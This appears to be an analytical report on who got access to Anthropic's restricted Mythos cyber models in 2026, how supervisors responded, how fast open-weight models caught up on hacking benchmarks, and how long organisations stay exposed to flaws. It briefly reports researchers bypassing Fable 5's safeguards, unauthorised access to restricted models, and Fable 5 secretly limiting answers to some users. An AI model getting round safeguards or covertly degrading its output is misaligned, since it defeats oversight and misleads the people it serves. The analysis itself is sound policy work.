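On 16 April, Pip White, Anthropic's head for the UK, Ireland and northern Europe, said that UK financial institutions would get Mythos "in the next week", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026). At the end of May, Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, said that UK banks had not yet worked out access. Most were still waiting on 14 July, nearly three months after White's announcement. Harriet Rees, chief information officer of Starling Bank and a government-appointed adviser on AI in finance, told Seers in *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call* that only a very small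 number of banks in Britain had access, mainly the UK operations of US lenders. The chief executive of one of Britain's largest banks had said the week before that the big lenders had no timeline for getting access.

At the start of June, The Next Web's *Anthropic is finally giving the EU access to Mythos* reported that UK financial institutions were among those that had recently gained access. That may be true of the American banks' London operations, but Bailey's and Rees's statements rule it out for most British lenders.

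The US export directive of 12 June explains only part of the wait. Four days after Anthropic received it, White House officials signalled "zero chance" of an exemption for Britain, according to *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* (Koopman, 2026). By then, eight weeks had already passed since White's announcement. The White House was reportedly blocking new partners in May, which may account for some of that time. In July, Anthropic told Reuters that it had begun rolling out Mythos 5 outside the United States.

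Euro-area banks had a similar experience. In late April, Reuters' sources expected them to get Mythos within days or weeks. Joachim Nagel, president of Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, had just called for all relevant institutions to have such technology "to avoid competitive distortions", according to Bloomberg Law's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026). His colleague Michael Theurer wanted Europe to request access officially. The Star's *EU should seek access to Anthropic's Mythos, Bundesbank says* (2026) quotes him as saying that without the model, banks could not "test which vulnerabilities it is capable of identifying". Disruption Banking reported that euro-area finance ministers put Mythos on the agenda of a meeting with bank supervisors, but talks between the EU and Anthropic had stalled by 22 May.

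Some bankers without access to Anthropic's Mythos accepted the restriction. Christian Sewing, chief executive of Deutsche Bank, said that everyone was trying to get access but that he thought it was right to limit it for now, according to techpartner.news' *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks*.

| Banks | Public evidence about Mythos, April to July 2026 | Status |
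|---|---|---|
| JPMorganChase | Anthropic named it as a launch partner | Confirmed |
| Goldman Sachs | Its chief executive said it had the model | Confirmed |
| Bank of America | An unnamed source said it was testing the model | Reported |
| Japan's three largest banks | An unnamed source expected access in late May, and the finance minister confirmed access for some institutions without naming them | Reported |
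| UK operations of US lenders | A government-appointed adviser said that a few had access | Confirmed for the group, but not for any named bank |
| Large British banks | Anthropic promised access in April, and one chief executive had no timeline in July | Announced, but not delivered by July |
| Euro-area banks | Unnamed sources expected access in April, and Reuters described the banks as excluded in July | Reported plan, not delivered by July |

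All of these banks have been able to apply for a Mythos-class model since October. Before then, they could apply for OpenAI's models instead.

### What supervisors asked of banks without the model

Bank supervisors could not give banks access to Mythos, so they told them to prepare for attackers who might have a similar model. Frank Elderson, vice chair of the European Central Bank's supervision arm, acknowledged in May that euro-area banks lacked access and said this made the matter more urgent. "Lack of access is not an excuse for inaction," he said in an interview quoted by Insurance Journal (2026). According to Startmag, he also wanted banks to immediately fix flaws they had treated as minor, because a model like Mythos can quickly combine several of them into a dangerous attack.

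On 7 July Claudia Buch, the ECB's chief supervisor, wrote to bank chief executives and gave them until 31 October to submit plans. Canepa reports in *ECB tells banks to bolster AI cyber defences* that banks were to start with systems connected to the internet and other exposed technology, including software from suppliers and open-source components. Buch also asked them to repair flaws faster, monitor their networks more closely, replace ageing technology and improve their plans for recovering from an attack. The ECB postponed a separate survey of banks' technology to give them time for this work.

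The order also covered the European units of JPMorganChase, Goldman Sachs, Citi and Morgan Stanley (Pape, 2026, *ECB tells banks*). At least two of the parent companies already had access to Mythos. Their European units faced the same deadline as euro-area competitors that had never used the model, although those units may not have been allowed to use their parents' access.

ActuIA's *AI & Banks* criticised the ECB for pressing banks to make Mythos part of their defences when the ECB had no power to get them access. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which governs how financial firms manage technology risks, gives them no right to a supplier's model. The ECB's July letter was more reasonable than this criticism implies, since a bank can carry out every measure in it without Mythos. Theurer's objection is harder to answer. A bank that cannot run the model has to guess which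 of its systems the model would break into first, and may spend its limited repair time on the wrong ones.

Other supervisors chose different methods:

- The Bank of Japan and Japan's Financial Services Agency told financial firms on 22 May to strengthen their defences, and generally expected them to start within about a month, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan CEO Links Frontier AI Use to Higher Cyber-Defense Costs* (2026).
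- The Bank of England set no public deadline. Bailey called the ECB's warning "sensible" but preferred to bring banks together to share what they knew about flaws in the system.
- The Federal Reserve's Bowman emphasised governance and risk management, with lighter supervision for lower-risk uses of AI.
- Canada's federal banking regulator warned the country's largest financial institutions about Mythos and similar models in July, according to Balu (2026), in *Canada Regulator Warns Banks About Cyber Risks of Anthropic's Claude Mythos*.

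Bailey's approach depends on banks with access sharing what they learn, but Glasswing limits what they can disclose. IEP Bocconi's *AI's Cyber Threat Demands a European Response* proposed instead that the ECB run one-off checks of the largest banks itself, with technical help from Anthropic if possible, and consider the results when setting each bank's requirements. A single arrangement with the ECB could then cover many banks that had no contract of their own.

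### Why access goes to suppliers of shared software

Anthropic gave priority to organisations whose code many others use. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company's previous model had found about 30 vulnerabilities in Firefox and Mythos almost 300, according to American Banker's *Mythos is 'very high risk'*. When Mozilla fixes one of these flaws, everyone who installs the update is safer, including staff at savings banks without access to Mythos. If Anthropic had instead given the model to ten thousand savings banks, many would have found the same flaw in Firefox, and all would have had to wait for Mozilla to fix it.

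Giving specialised suppliers access also helps their customers. Broadridge, an American company whose technology much of the financial sector uses, joined Glasswing in June to look for flaws in its own systems. Its customers benefit from the repairs without using Mythos.

This approach cannot cover everything a company runs. A bank in Lyon might use an operating system from Microsoft, a database from another large supplier, an accounting package from a local firm and a loan-approval program that its own staff wrote in the 1990s. Glasswing partners can repair the operating system and perhaps the database. The local firm may have no access to a strong model, and nobody outside the bank will examine the loan program. The bank also configures its own systems, including who can log in and which machines can exchange data. If it leaves an old administrator account open to the internet, an attacker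 can get in even if the software has no flaws.

A company's own code can take the longest to repair. Jamie Dimon, chief executive of JPMorganChase, said his bank could probably handle the vulnerabilities in its own applications in "a year or so". JPMorganChase had the model from the first day and has far more engineers than most banks. A bank with fewer engineers that got the model six months later would probably finish well after JPMorganChase, unless it had much less code to examine.

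Software that nobody maintains is even harder to patch. If the maker of a hospital's laboratory system has gone out of business, there may be no one with the source code or the legal right to change it. Mark McCreary, a lawyer and security chief at the firm Fox Rothschild, told Kutler and Weldon that Mythos can find flaws in a program's object code without seeing the source code. The hospital could therefore find weaknesses in its old system, but so could an attacker with a comparable model. Without a patch, the hospital could only isolate the machine or replace it.

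The supplier route also creates work for companies outside it. McCreary reported that Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks and Oracle were issuing many more patches because of what Mythos had found. Many companies must test each patch before installing it, because an update that stops a payment system can do as much harm as an attack.

### Hospitals, utilities, volunteers and poorer countries

Hospitals and local utilities usually write little of their own software, so they benefit from fixes to common products but depend on specialist makers for their most important equipment. Many of Anthropic's new partners in June were vendors, so a "healthcare" partner could be a company that makes patient-record software rather than a hospital. Without the partners' names, outsiders cannot tell how many hospitals or water companies use the model directly.

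Open-source maintainers look after freely available code, often as volunteers. Big companies depend heavily on their work, and stronger models increase the number of flaws that others report to them. Anthropic said in June that it was working on ways to make these reports easier for maintainers to sort, and was discussing with other organisations how to expand the checking and repair of open-source code. Dimon suggested that the big banks work together to patch the open-source programs they all use. This would help more than giving each volunteer an account, because the model has already found many flaws and volunteers have little time to fix them.

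Companies in poorer countries are in the weakest position. They use many of the same operating systems and browsers as everyone else and can install the same patches. But Glasswing partners are unlikely to take an interest in a tax-filing system or mobile-payment service from a domestic contractor. In June Anthropic said it intended to expand its geographical reach much further. Companies have not needed an invitation since applications opened in October, but the other obstacles remain.

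### What a company needs besides permission

The price of a Mythos model has fallen by about two thirds since April. The dollar price is the same in Bangladesh as in the United States, but most medium-sized companies will probably spend less on the model than on the people who deal with its findings.

Those people have to confirm that each flaw is real, decide which to repair first, write a patch and check that nothing else breaks. Anthropic reported on 22 May that it and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities, an average of about 200 for each partner. If a regional bank had 200 such findings and each took two working days to check, repair and test, the work would take 400 days. That is nearly a year's work for two specialists, who may be the only ones the bank has.

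Companies need more than money to benefit from access. Allison Sagraves, formerly chief data officer of M&T Bank in the United States, told Kutler and Weldon that most institutions "have nothing built to absorb this volume". In her experience, nobody at these institutions is clearly responsible for how quickly problems get fixed. A bank that bought access before assigning that responsibility would mainly get a longer list of known weaknesses, which would be valuable to a thief.

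Data rules also complicate some tasks. Source code seldom contains personal information, so a hospital could often send it to an American server without exposing patients' data. But investigating a break-in may require sending logs and documents that contain patient or customer data, and European law restricts transferring such data outside the EU. Banks must also manage the risks of relying on outside technology suppliers. Rohit Dhawan, head of AI at Lloyds Banking Group and another government-appointed adviser, suggested that Britain could designate AI companies as "critical" suppliers to finance, which would bring them under the oversight of financial regulators.

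The developers' vetting also favours companies that already have good security. A town's water company, for example, might have to hire a contractor to meet the conditions.

### Whether early access gives partners a commercial advantage

Nagel's remark about "competitive distortions" raised the possibility that Glasswing helps its members win business from rivals. The evidence for banks is mixed. In May, according to Reuters, large US banks with early access were rushing to fix scores of weaknesses that Mythos had flagged. A European competitor with similar flaws did not get the same warning. The European Systemic Risk Board, an EU body that monitors threats to the financial system, described scenarios in which cyberattacks gradually eroded confidence in smaller banks or caused runs on companies seen as less secure. Early access would be a large advantage if customers began to judge banks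 by how secure they seemed, but there is no public evidence yet that they do.

Executives at some banks with access resent having to pay for frontier AI to repair flaws that it exposed. In November Dimon compared using frontier models for cyber defence to "buying a fire extinguisher from the arsonists", according to a Financial Times report summarised by Tiarsmith (2026) in *Jamie Dimon Says It's Like "Buying A Fire Extinguisher From The Arsonists"*. Executives at two other major banks shared his resentment. 董 (2026), in *纵火者来卖灭火器！银行业怒斥AI巨头*, a Chinese account of the same report, adds that an executive at a large US bank expected updating systems to cost more than using AI would save.

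Banks would face some of that cost with or without access to a frontier model such as Mythos. They expect to replace their encryption sooner than planned after AI companies reported new weaknesses in cryptography. Boston Consulting Group estimates that a rushed replacement would cost the industry $25 billion, compared with about $12 billion for an orderly one.

The developers' commercial gain is easier to see. One bank chief executive told the Financial Times that the bank had moved to cheaper models for almost everything except dealing with the weaknesses that the frontier developers had exposed. In response to the banks' complaints, Amodei said Anthropic had taken "pro-safety and commercially costly" steps, including delaying the release of Mythos. Anthropic did lose sales to the public because of the delay, which is a fair answer to the charge that it restricted the model to make money.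 But those lost sales don't show whether the restriction put JPMorganChase's rivals at a disadvantage.

Security firms have a stronger complaint than banks because they compete on the quality of their tools. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks had Mythos Preview from the first day, while a small penetration-testing firm without an invitation had to wait 26 weeks to apply for a model of that class. During that time, the partners could repair their own products and learn how to work with the model. Their advantage was limited because Glasswing restricted members to defensive use and OpenAI was offering strong models to other security teams. Glasswing also created demand that brought some companies new business. Synack, which sells security testing, launched a "Glasswing-Readiness Assessment" using its own AI agent. Measuring the partners' advantage would require comparing the contracts that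 they and similar outsiders won over those months, but no such figures are public.

The law could make access more valuable. Thomas Vartanian, who heads the Financial Technology & Cybersecurity Center, expects banks to have to decide whether their legal duty of care requires them to use Mythos or a similar product. If courts or regulators ruled that it did, a bank that a developer had turned down could be held to a standard it could not meet.

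Anthropic's main defence of its selection is that wider distribution would have turned the model into a weapon, according to The Next Web's *BNP Paribas works with Mistral on a European answer to Anthropic's Mythos*. Dimon agreed in July, comparing a broad release of Mythos to "giving ballistic missiles to individuals" (Quartz, 2026). His bank already had the model, so he had an interest in the restriction. Sewing, who had no such interest, also supported limits. Anthropic can also argue that many of the repairs help its partners' competitors, because a bank that fixes a flaw in Linux fixes it for every other bank. Any lasting advantage for partners is therefore likely to come from private repairs to their own code.

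The US government's secrecy about its trusted partners makes these advantages harder to check. A company that loses a contract to a trusted partner may not know that its competitor had the model first. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, Nolan (2026) reports that smaller and open-source developers fear losing customers to closed models that appear to have government approval.

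## How soon do comparable capabilities reach attackers and the public?

An organisation with a restricted model has an advantage only until attackers get a comparable one. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview was the only model known to have completed AISI's simulated attack on a company network. By the end of November anyone could download a Chinese model that performs about as well in such tests as Mythos 5, Anthropic's model from June.

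One way a capability spreads is through the publication of a model's weights, as happened with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Rival developers also build comparable models, sometimes by training them on a stronger model's answers. Users get around the filters on public models, or use restricted models without permission. Programmers can also write software that makes weaker models more capable.

### Rival developers

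OpenAI released GPT-5.5 about 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. On AISI's 32-step network attack, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 runs and Mythos Preview in 3 of 10, a difference too small to mean much. The Decoder's *OpenAI opens GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted security researchers* reports that GPT-5.5 did slightly better on individual expert-level tasks, so the two models were roughly equal. Anthropic regained the lead in May with a newer version of Mythos Preview.

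OpenAI must have been training GPT-5.5 well before April, so it did not copy Mythos in 16 days. The two companies had reached a similar level at about the same time. Other developers followed, and by July four publicly released closed models had completed the same attack, according to UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by the British institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

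Sceptics have used GPT-5.5 to argue that the alarm about Mythos was exaggerated. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* summarises their argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests and its launch caused no catastrophe. But the public version of GPT-5.5 had filters and refused to write exploits, so the absence of an immediate disaster does not show that the same model would be harmless without those filters.

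On 2 June Anthropic predicted that many other AI companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, and that they could release them without safeguards against misuse. It didn't explain how it reached this estimate, beyond saying that Mythos Preview continued a long-term trend. Counting from that date, the window opened on 2 December. By then OpenAI had gone well past Mythos Preview, and Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that makes Kimi, had caught up with Mythos 5. That makes two companies, or three if Google's Gemini 4 counts, which is fewer than the "many" Anthropic predicted. The more worrying part of the prediction, a release without working safeguards, came true slightly early, when Moonshot published its model's weights in November.

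### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model cannot monitor its users, close their accounts or recall the model. The developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can often undo that training easily. Some developers put little effort into this training. The safety non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive cyber tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

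In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. AISI paired each open model with the closed model that performed about as well, then counted the months between their releases. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did as well as Claude Opus 4.6, from February, on 70 short tasks. On simulated network attacks, which require sticking to a long plan, it only matched Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. CAISI, the American centre, also judged GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities similar to those of Opus 4.6.

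AISI had not adapted its methods to the open models, so it thought its set-up probably underestimated them slightly. More importantly, Opus 4.6 came out before Mythos Preview, so the July estimate could not show whether open-weight developers would need four months or two years to match the big jump in April.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July, gave a first indication. UK AISI / CAISI reported that it reached step 17 of the 32-step attack on average, compared with step 28.5 for the leading US models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. On ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web pages' code in Chrome, it never gained full control of the target, while the leading models did so 20 times on average. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reported that Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to complete one of the firm's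 long attack scenarios, which no publicly evaluated model could do at the end of 2025, but that it produced no verified results in tests on real targets.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Its model page, *GLM-5.3*, gives Z.ai's own results for several models:

| Model | Weights | CyberGym (finding and confirming known flaws) | ExploitBench (exploiting flaws in Chrome's engine) | ExploitGym (exploits completed within 6 hours, of 869) |
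|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 77.2% | 24.4% | 39 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 80.0% | 32.2% | 70 |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 84.5% | 54.4% | 130 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | 83.8% | 78.0% | 247 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 83.6% | 76.5% | 293 |

By August the open models had caught up at finding known flaws, but the best closed models still completed about twice as many exploits. Z.ai acknowledged this gap, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. But Z.ai more than doubled its ExploitBench score in two months, from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3, solely by training the same base model further. Other organisations with enough computing power could try the same with downloaded weights.

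Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company acknowledged it could not control how people used or changed the model afterwards. Three days after the announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that such models would likely "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Brockman had a commercial reason to give this warning because OpenAI competes with Z.ai, but AISI has no such interest and has raised the same concern.

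Moonshot presented Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October and said that it had reduced the model's offensive cyber abilities (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). It published the weights in November. On 8 December, AISI reported that Kimi and Claude Mythos 5 performed comparably on three new ranges with stronger security measures than its older ones (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). On a small company network, Kimi completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close (Martin, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, 2026). Each successful attack with Kimi cost about $42.

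Kimi did not refuse any of AISI's tasks, and AISI did not have to modify or jailbreak it. Whatever Moonshot removed, Kimi still matched a model that the US government had barred foreigners from using in June. However, the samples are small, and nobody was defending the networks. Neither model could break into Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed in every run.

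Lawfare's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argued that open-weight models were already so useful to attackers that restricting Mythos no longer mattered much. The July results count against that view, because Kimi K3 was still far behind at writing exploits. By December the argument was much stronger for Mythos 5, but it still did not apply to GPT-6 Astra.

The danger from open models can also grow even if their lag behind closed models stays the same. AISI estimates that the length of task a model can complete 80% of the time, measured in human working time, doubles every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, open models that stay five months behind will always handle tasks about half as long as the best closed models do, but those tasks will keep getting longer.

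### Ergo and the limits of coding scores

Amazon released the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December. Ergo is the strongest American open-weight model on the coding tests that Amazon (2026) reports, but the launch results include no cyber test. On Amazon's own software tasks, which it kept out of the training data, Ergo scored 65.4%, compared with 55.3% for GPT-5.5, 58.6% for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 80.8% for GPT-6 Astra.

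Ergo's coding scores are a reason to test it on cyber ranges soon, but they do not establish that it is better at hacking than GPT-5.5, which was level with Mythos Preview in April. Kimi K3 scored 88.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, almost the same as Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but it scored less than half as much as either on ExploitBench. Writing exploits requires coding ability, but developers can train a model to be much better at one than the other.

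### Could small public models have found the same flaws?

Some critics of Anthropic have claimed that small models already available to the public could find the flaws credited to Mythos. Whether this is true can depend on the task, because recognising a flaw in code that somebody has already singled out is much easier than finding it in a whole program.

Suppose a program consists of 50,000 functions, which are short blocks of code, and one contains a serious flaw. A small model spots the flaw nine times out of ten when given that function, but raises a false alarm on 2% of sound functions. If a tester gives it only the flawed function, it will usually look as capable as Mythos. If it has to go through the whole program, it will produce about 1,000 false alarms along with the one real flaw. At an hour each, checking them would take a specialist around six months. A model that examines one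 function at a time will also miss flaws that arise only from the way distant parts of a program interact.

A fair comparison would therefore give both models the whole program without hints and count false alarms as well as discoveries. It would also include repaired versions of the code, to test whether the models detect the flaw or just flag everything as suspicious. In Anthropic's June test, several weaker models found the same flaws as Fable 5, but that test was closer to the easy task because someone had already chosen the program.

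The critics are still partly right, because software can do some of the work that a weaker model can't. A program can feed the model code in small pieces, have a second model check each flaw it reports, and run the suspicious code to see whether it crashes. Different models can also make up for each other's weaknesses. *DeepSeek v4 thinks different, which increases open-weight hacking capabilities* (Lebovic, 2026) compared two open-weight models on ten simulated break-ins. DeepSeek v4 Pro was the weaker model, but it approached the tasks differently, so the two together could do more than the better model alone.

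Larger public models can find unknown flaws in real software. Z.ai reported in August that its GLM models had found more than 2,400 vulnerabilities, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity. Some were in the Linux kernel. But GLM-5.3, with 753 billion parameters, is not a small model, and Z.ai's count does not show how much its staff helped. There is stronger evidence that public models could soon find many of the same kinds of flaw as Mythos than that small ones could already have replaced it in April. The open models took longer to become reliable at writing exploits.

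### Distillation

Distillation, which is training a model on a stronger model's answers, can save a developer much of the work of figuring out how to produce good answers. Developers commonly use it on their own models, and it is not in itself illegal, but Anthropic and OpenAI prohibit customers from using it to build competing models.

In July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to improve Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that this could explain Kimi K3's odd profile. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for attacks, so a company copying Fable's answers would collect many examples of good programming but few exploits. If so, besides stopping individual misuse, the filters kept examples of the most dangerous skill out of a competitor's training data.

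The explanation is plausible but unproven. Because of the American export directive, Fable 5 had been public for only about 18 days when Kimi K3 came out. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 within months, so the protection did not last. A developer can train a model to hack without copying a competitor's, by having it practise on simulated systems and rewarding success. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws this way.

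On 8 September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, The Next Web reported that month. Chinese officials had already defended the practice as a standard technique in talks in July, according to a November Reuters report. An American official told Reuters that Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Better protection of American models would lengthen the delay before attackers get comparable capabilities considerably if the official is right, but only a little if the other two are.

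Such protection can also harm honest customers. Anthropic apologised on 11 June after it emerged that Fable 5 had secretly limited its answers to users suspected of trying to replicate it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself*. A foreign bank using the model to check its software could not have known whether the answers it received were limited.

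The US government has few ways to restrict a model that is already public. The August framework leaves out open models, but Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* lists other measures officials have considered, such as trade restrictions on Chinese AI companies and liability for American firms that host their models. These measures could reduce legitimate use in the United States, but criminals would still have their copies.

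### Bypassed filters and unauthorised use

An attacker who can access an American model directly doesn't have to wait for an open one. Researchers got around Fable 5's filters within three days of its release. Anthropic has since blocked that narrow bypass, but an attacker needs only one that works for long enough. This route can be very fast, but it is less dependable than downloading a model because the developer can notice the misuse and close the account.

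Matthew Ferren, a former US Defense Department strategist, wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations article that unauthorised parties had reportedly gained access to restricted models, and that this had contributed to the government's change of course in June. He did not identify the parties or explain how they got in. The consequences would depend heavily on whether they obtained a login, which the developer can revoke, or the weights, which would let them keep the model permanently. No public report confirms a theft of the weights of Mythos or any of OpenAI's restricted models.

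### A range for the attacker delay

The main forecasts can now be compared with events:

| Estimate | Date and method | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Many other companies have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months (Anthropic) | 2 June, no method given | At least two other companies do, and one has published its weights |
| China's leading models are three to eight months behind (Council on Foreign Relations) | 22 June, cites unspecified estimates | Kimi K3.1 Pro came out four and a half months after Mythos 5 |
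| Open-weight models are four to seven months behind on cyber tasks (AISI) | July, matched test results | Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came about five to six months after Mythos 5 |
| Today's best closed capabilities are likely to reach open-weight models in 2027 (Britain's NCSC, quoted by AISI) | December, expert assessment | Too early to tell |

Attackers probably get a comparable open-weight model four to eight months after the public learns of a new closed one. The lower end fits Kimi K3, which in late July could complete the attack that had made Mythos Preview famous in April, though only once in ten attempts. The upper end fits Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out seven to eight months after the Mythos Preview announcement. At that pace, attackers would get an open-weight model comparable to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September, between January and May 2027. This agrees with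 the NCSC's assessment.

The delay before attackers get comparable capabilities is somewhat longer when counted from the date the developer first has the model. Anthropic and OpenAI don't usually publish that date, but the extra time could be weeks or months.

The delay could be much shorter for some attackers. Those with a stolen account or a working bypass of a model's safeguards may need only days. A government could also have built a strong model in secret, which estimates based on public releases would miss. For less capable criminals, the delay may be longer. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so it needs data-centre hardware, and a bank with a security team is harder to attack than a simulated network without defenders. Low prices help criminals get around the hardware problem and partly make up for the difficulty of real targets. If an attempt costs tens of dollars, an attacker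 can afford many failures against organisations that don't monitor their networks.

The range could also change quickly. Another jump like the one in April, or tighter controls on advanced chips, could leave open-weight developers further behind. Moonshot and Z.ai could decide to keep their strongest models closed, and both have already taken some precautions over cyber risks. But the lag shortened between 2025 and mid-2026, and Z.ai's two months of extra training show how fast an existing open model can improve.

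## Who is exposed in the meantime?

How long a particular hospital or bank is in danger depends on the flaw and who has to repair it, as well as on the four to eight months before attackers get a comparable open-weight model. Attackers can use some flaws long before then, because a published patch reveals where the flaw was. Other flaws are in programs that no outsider has examined, and may do no harm until somebody examines those programs with a strong model.

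### From discovery to installation

Suppose a company in Project Glasswing uses Mythos to examine a free database program that thousands of other organisations also run, and the model reports a flaw. At first only the company knows, and perhaps Anthropic, which monitors how customers use the model. Once a specialist confirms the flaw, the company reports it privately to the volunteers who maintain the program. They publish a patch, which each organisation running the database then has to install.

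| Stage | Who knows about the flaw | Who is safer |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | The finder, and possibly the AI developer | Nobody |
| Checking | Also any outside security firm that confirms it | Nobody |
| Private report | Also the software's maintainers | Nobody, unless the maintainers run the software for their customers |
| Patch | Anyone who compares the old and new versions | Those who install it |
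| Publication of the details | Everyone | Those who have installed the patch |

Software is quicker to fix when its maker runs it on its own machines. Anthropic reported that by May, Cloudflare, whose network carries the traffic of many websites, had found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical in severity. When Cloudflare fixes its own servers, its customers get the fix without doing anything.

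Before a patch exists, an organisation that knows about a flaw can still protect itself, for example by disconnecting the affected system from the internet. The company in the example could do this, but the database's other users could not, because nobody had told them about the flaw. European governments complained about this in the spring. The Next Web reported that Mythos had found flaws in systems that European banks rely on daily, and that no European institution could see the findings. There is a good reason for secrecy at this stage, however, because if the maintainers warned thousands of users before they had a patch, at least one of the warnings would probably reach an attacker.

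### How a patch alerts attackers

To find an unknown flaw, an attacker has to search a whole program, which may have a million lines. Once a patch is out, the attacker can compare the old and new versions and read only the lines that changed. If the new version checks the length of a piece of data before copying it, the old version presumably did not, and the attacker can try sending the old version data that is too long.

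A much weaker model than Mythos can help turn a patch into an exploit, because the patch shows where the flaw is, and finding it is the hardest part of the search. Stronger models speed up the remaining work, as GPT-6 Cyber's exploits for known Linux flaws show.

Attackers can be quick to exploit newly disclosed flaws. Root, a company that sells patches for older versions of software, says that attackers began exploiting a flaw in ActiveMQ, which passes messages between business systems, nine days after its disclosure. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 13 years. Root has an interest in making patches seem urgent, but official warnings describe similar cases. The NCSC's *Exploitation of vulnerabilities affecting Citrix NetScaler ADC and Citrix NetScaler Gateway* urged British organisations to deal promptly with several flaws in Citrix network equipment, two of which attackers were already exploiting.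 These cases do not show that the attackers used AI.

Describing a patch vaguely doesn't stop attackers from seeing the changed code, and it makes it harder for users to judge which patches to install first. By convention, researchers publish the details of a flaw 90 days after finding it, or about 45 days after a patch if that comes sooner, and Anthropic follows the same timetable. An organisation that takes 50 days to test and install a patch is therefore still running the old version when the details come out.

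### Counting the days

An organisation's exposure to a flaw is the number of days on which attackers can use the flaw and the organisation has not yet repaired it:

exposure = the larger of zero and (day of repair − day attackers can use the flaw)

The day of repair is the day the organisation installs the patch or corrects its own program, which can be much later than the day the patch appears. If the repair comes first, the exposure is zero.

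In a hypothetical example, a developer announces a new model on day 0. The maker of a widely used program, who has access to the model, finds a flaw and publishes a patch on day 60. Attackers study the patch and can use the flaw from day 62. A Glasswing partner that runs the program installs the patch on day 65, so it is exposed for 3 days. An outsider with fewer staff installs it on day 110 and is exposed for 48 days.

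The outsider also has a program that its own staff wrote. No partner examines this program and no patch reveals its flaws, so attackers cannot find them until they have a comparable model, on day 180. The outsider gets access to a strong model on day 200 and needs 100 days to find and repair the flaws, so it is exposed for 120 days, from day 180 to day 300.

| Organisation and software | Exposure in the example | With access 100 days earlier | With faster repair |
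|---|---|---|---|
| Partner, shared program | 3 days | No change | 0 days, if it installs the patch on day 62 |
| Outsider, shared program | 48 days | No change | 23 days, if it installs the patch on day 85 |
| Outsider, its own program | 120 days | 20 days | 70 days, if the work takes 50 days instead of 100 |

Earlier access does not help either organisation with the shared program, because both have to wait for the same patch. The partner is exposed for 45 fewer days only because it installs the patch sooner. For the outsider's own program, however, getting the model 100 days earlier would remove 100 days of exposure. If the outsider also worked faster, it would finish on day 150, before attackers were ready.

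The outsider also gains from the maker's access to the model. Suppose the maker had no model and attackers found the flaw themselves on day 180. If the maker noticed the attacks and published a patch on day 200, the outsider would install it on day 250, after 70 days of exposure instead of 48. No patch would exist for the first 20 of those days. But an organisation that never installs patches is worse off when the maker has the model, because attackers can use the flaw from day 62 instead of day 180.

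The formula counts days but does not measure damage. A flaw in a login page that anyone on the internet can reach matters more than one in a machine that few people can connect to. Real organisations also have many flaws at once, each with its own dates.

### How far the repairs have got

Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by late May. Outsiders cannot track whether those flaws have been fixed, because Anthropic withholds most details to protect the software's users. Anthropic publishes much more about the open-source projects it examines itself. It tracks these findings on a public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026), and the security mailing list Openwall preserved the figures from May (Openwall, 2026).

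| Open-source findings by Anthropic's models | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws with a known patch | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws with a known patch | 6% | 12% |

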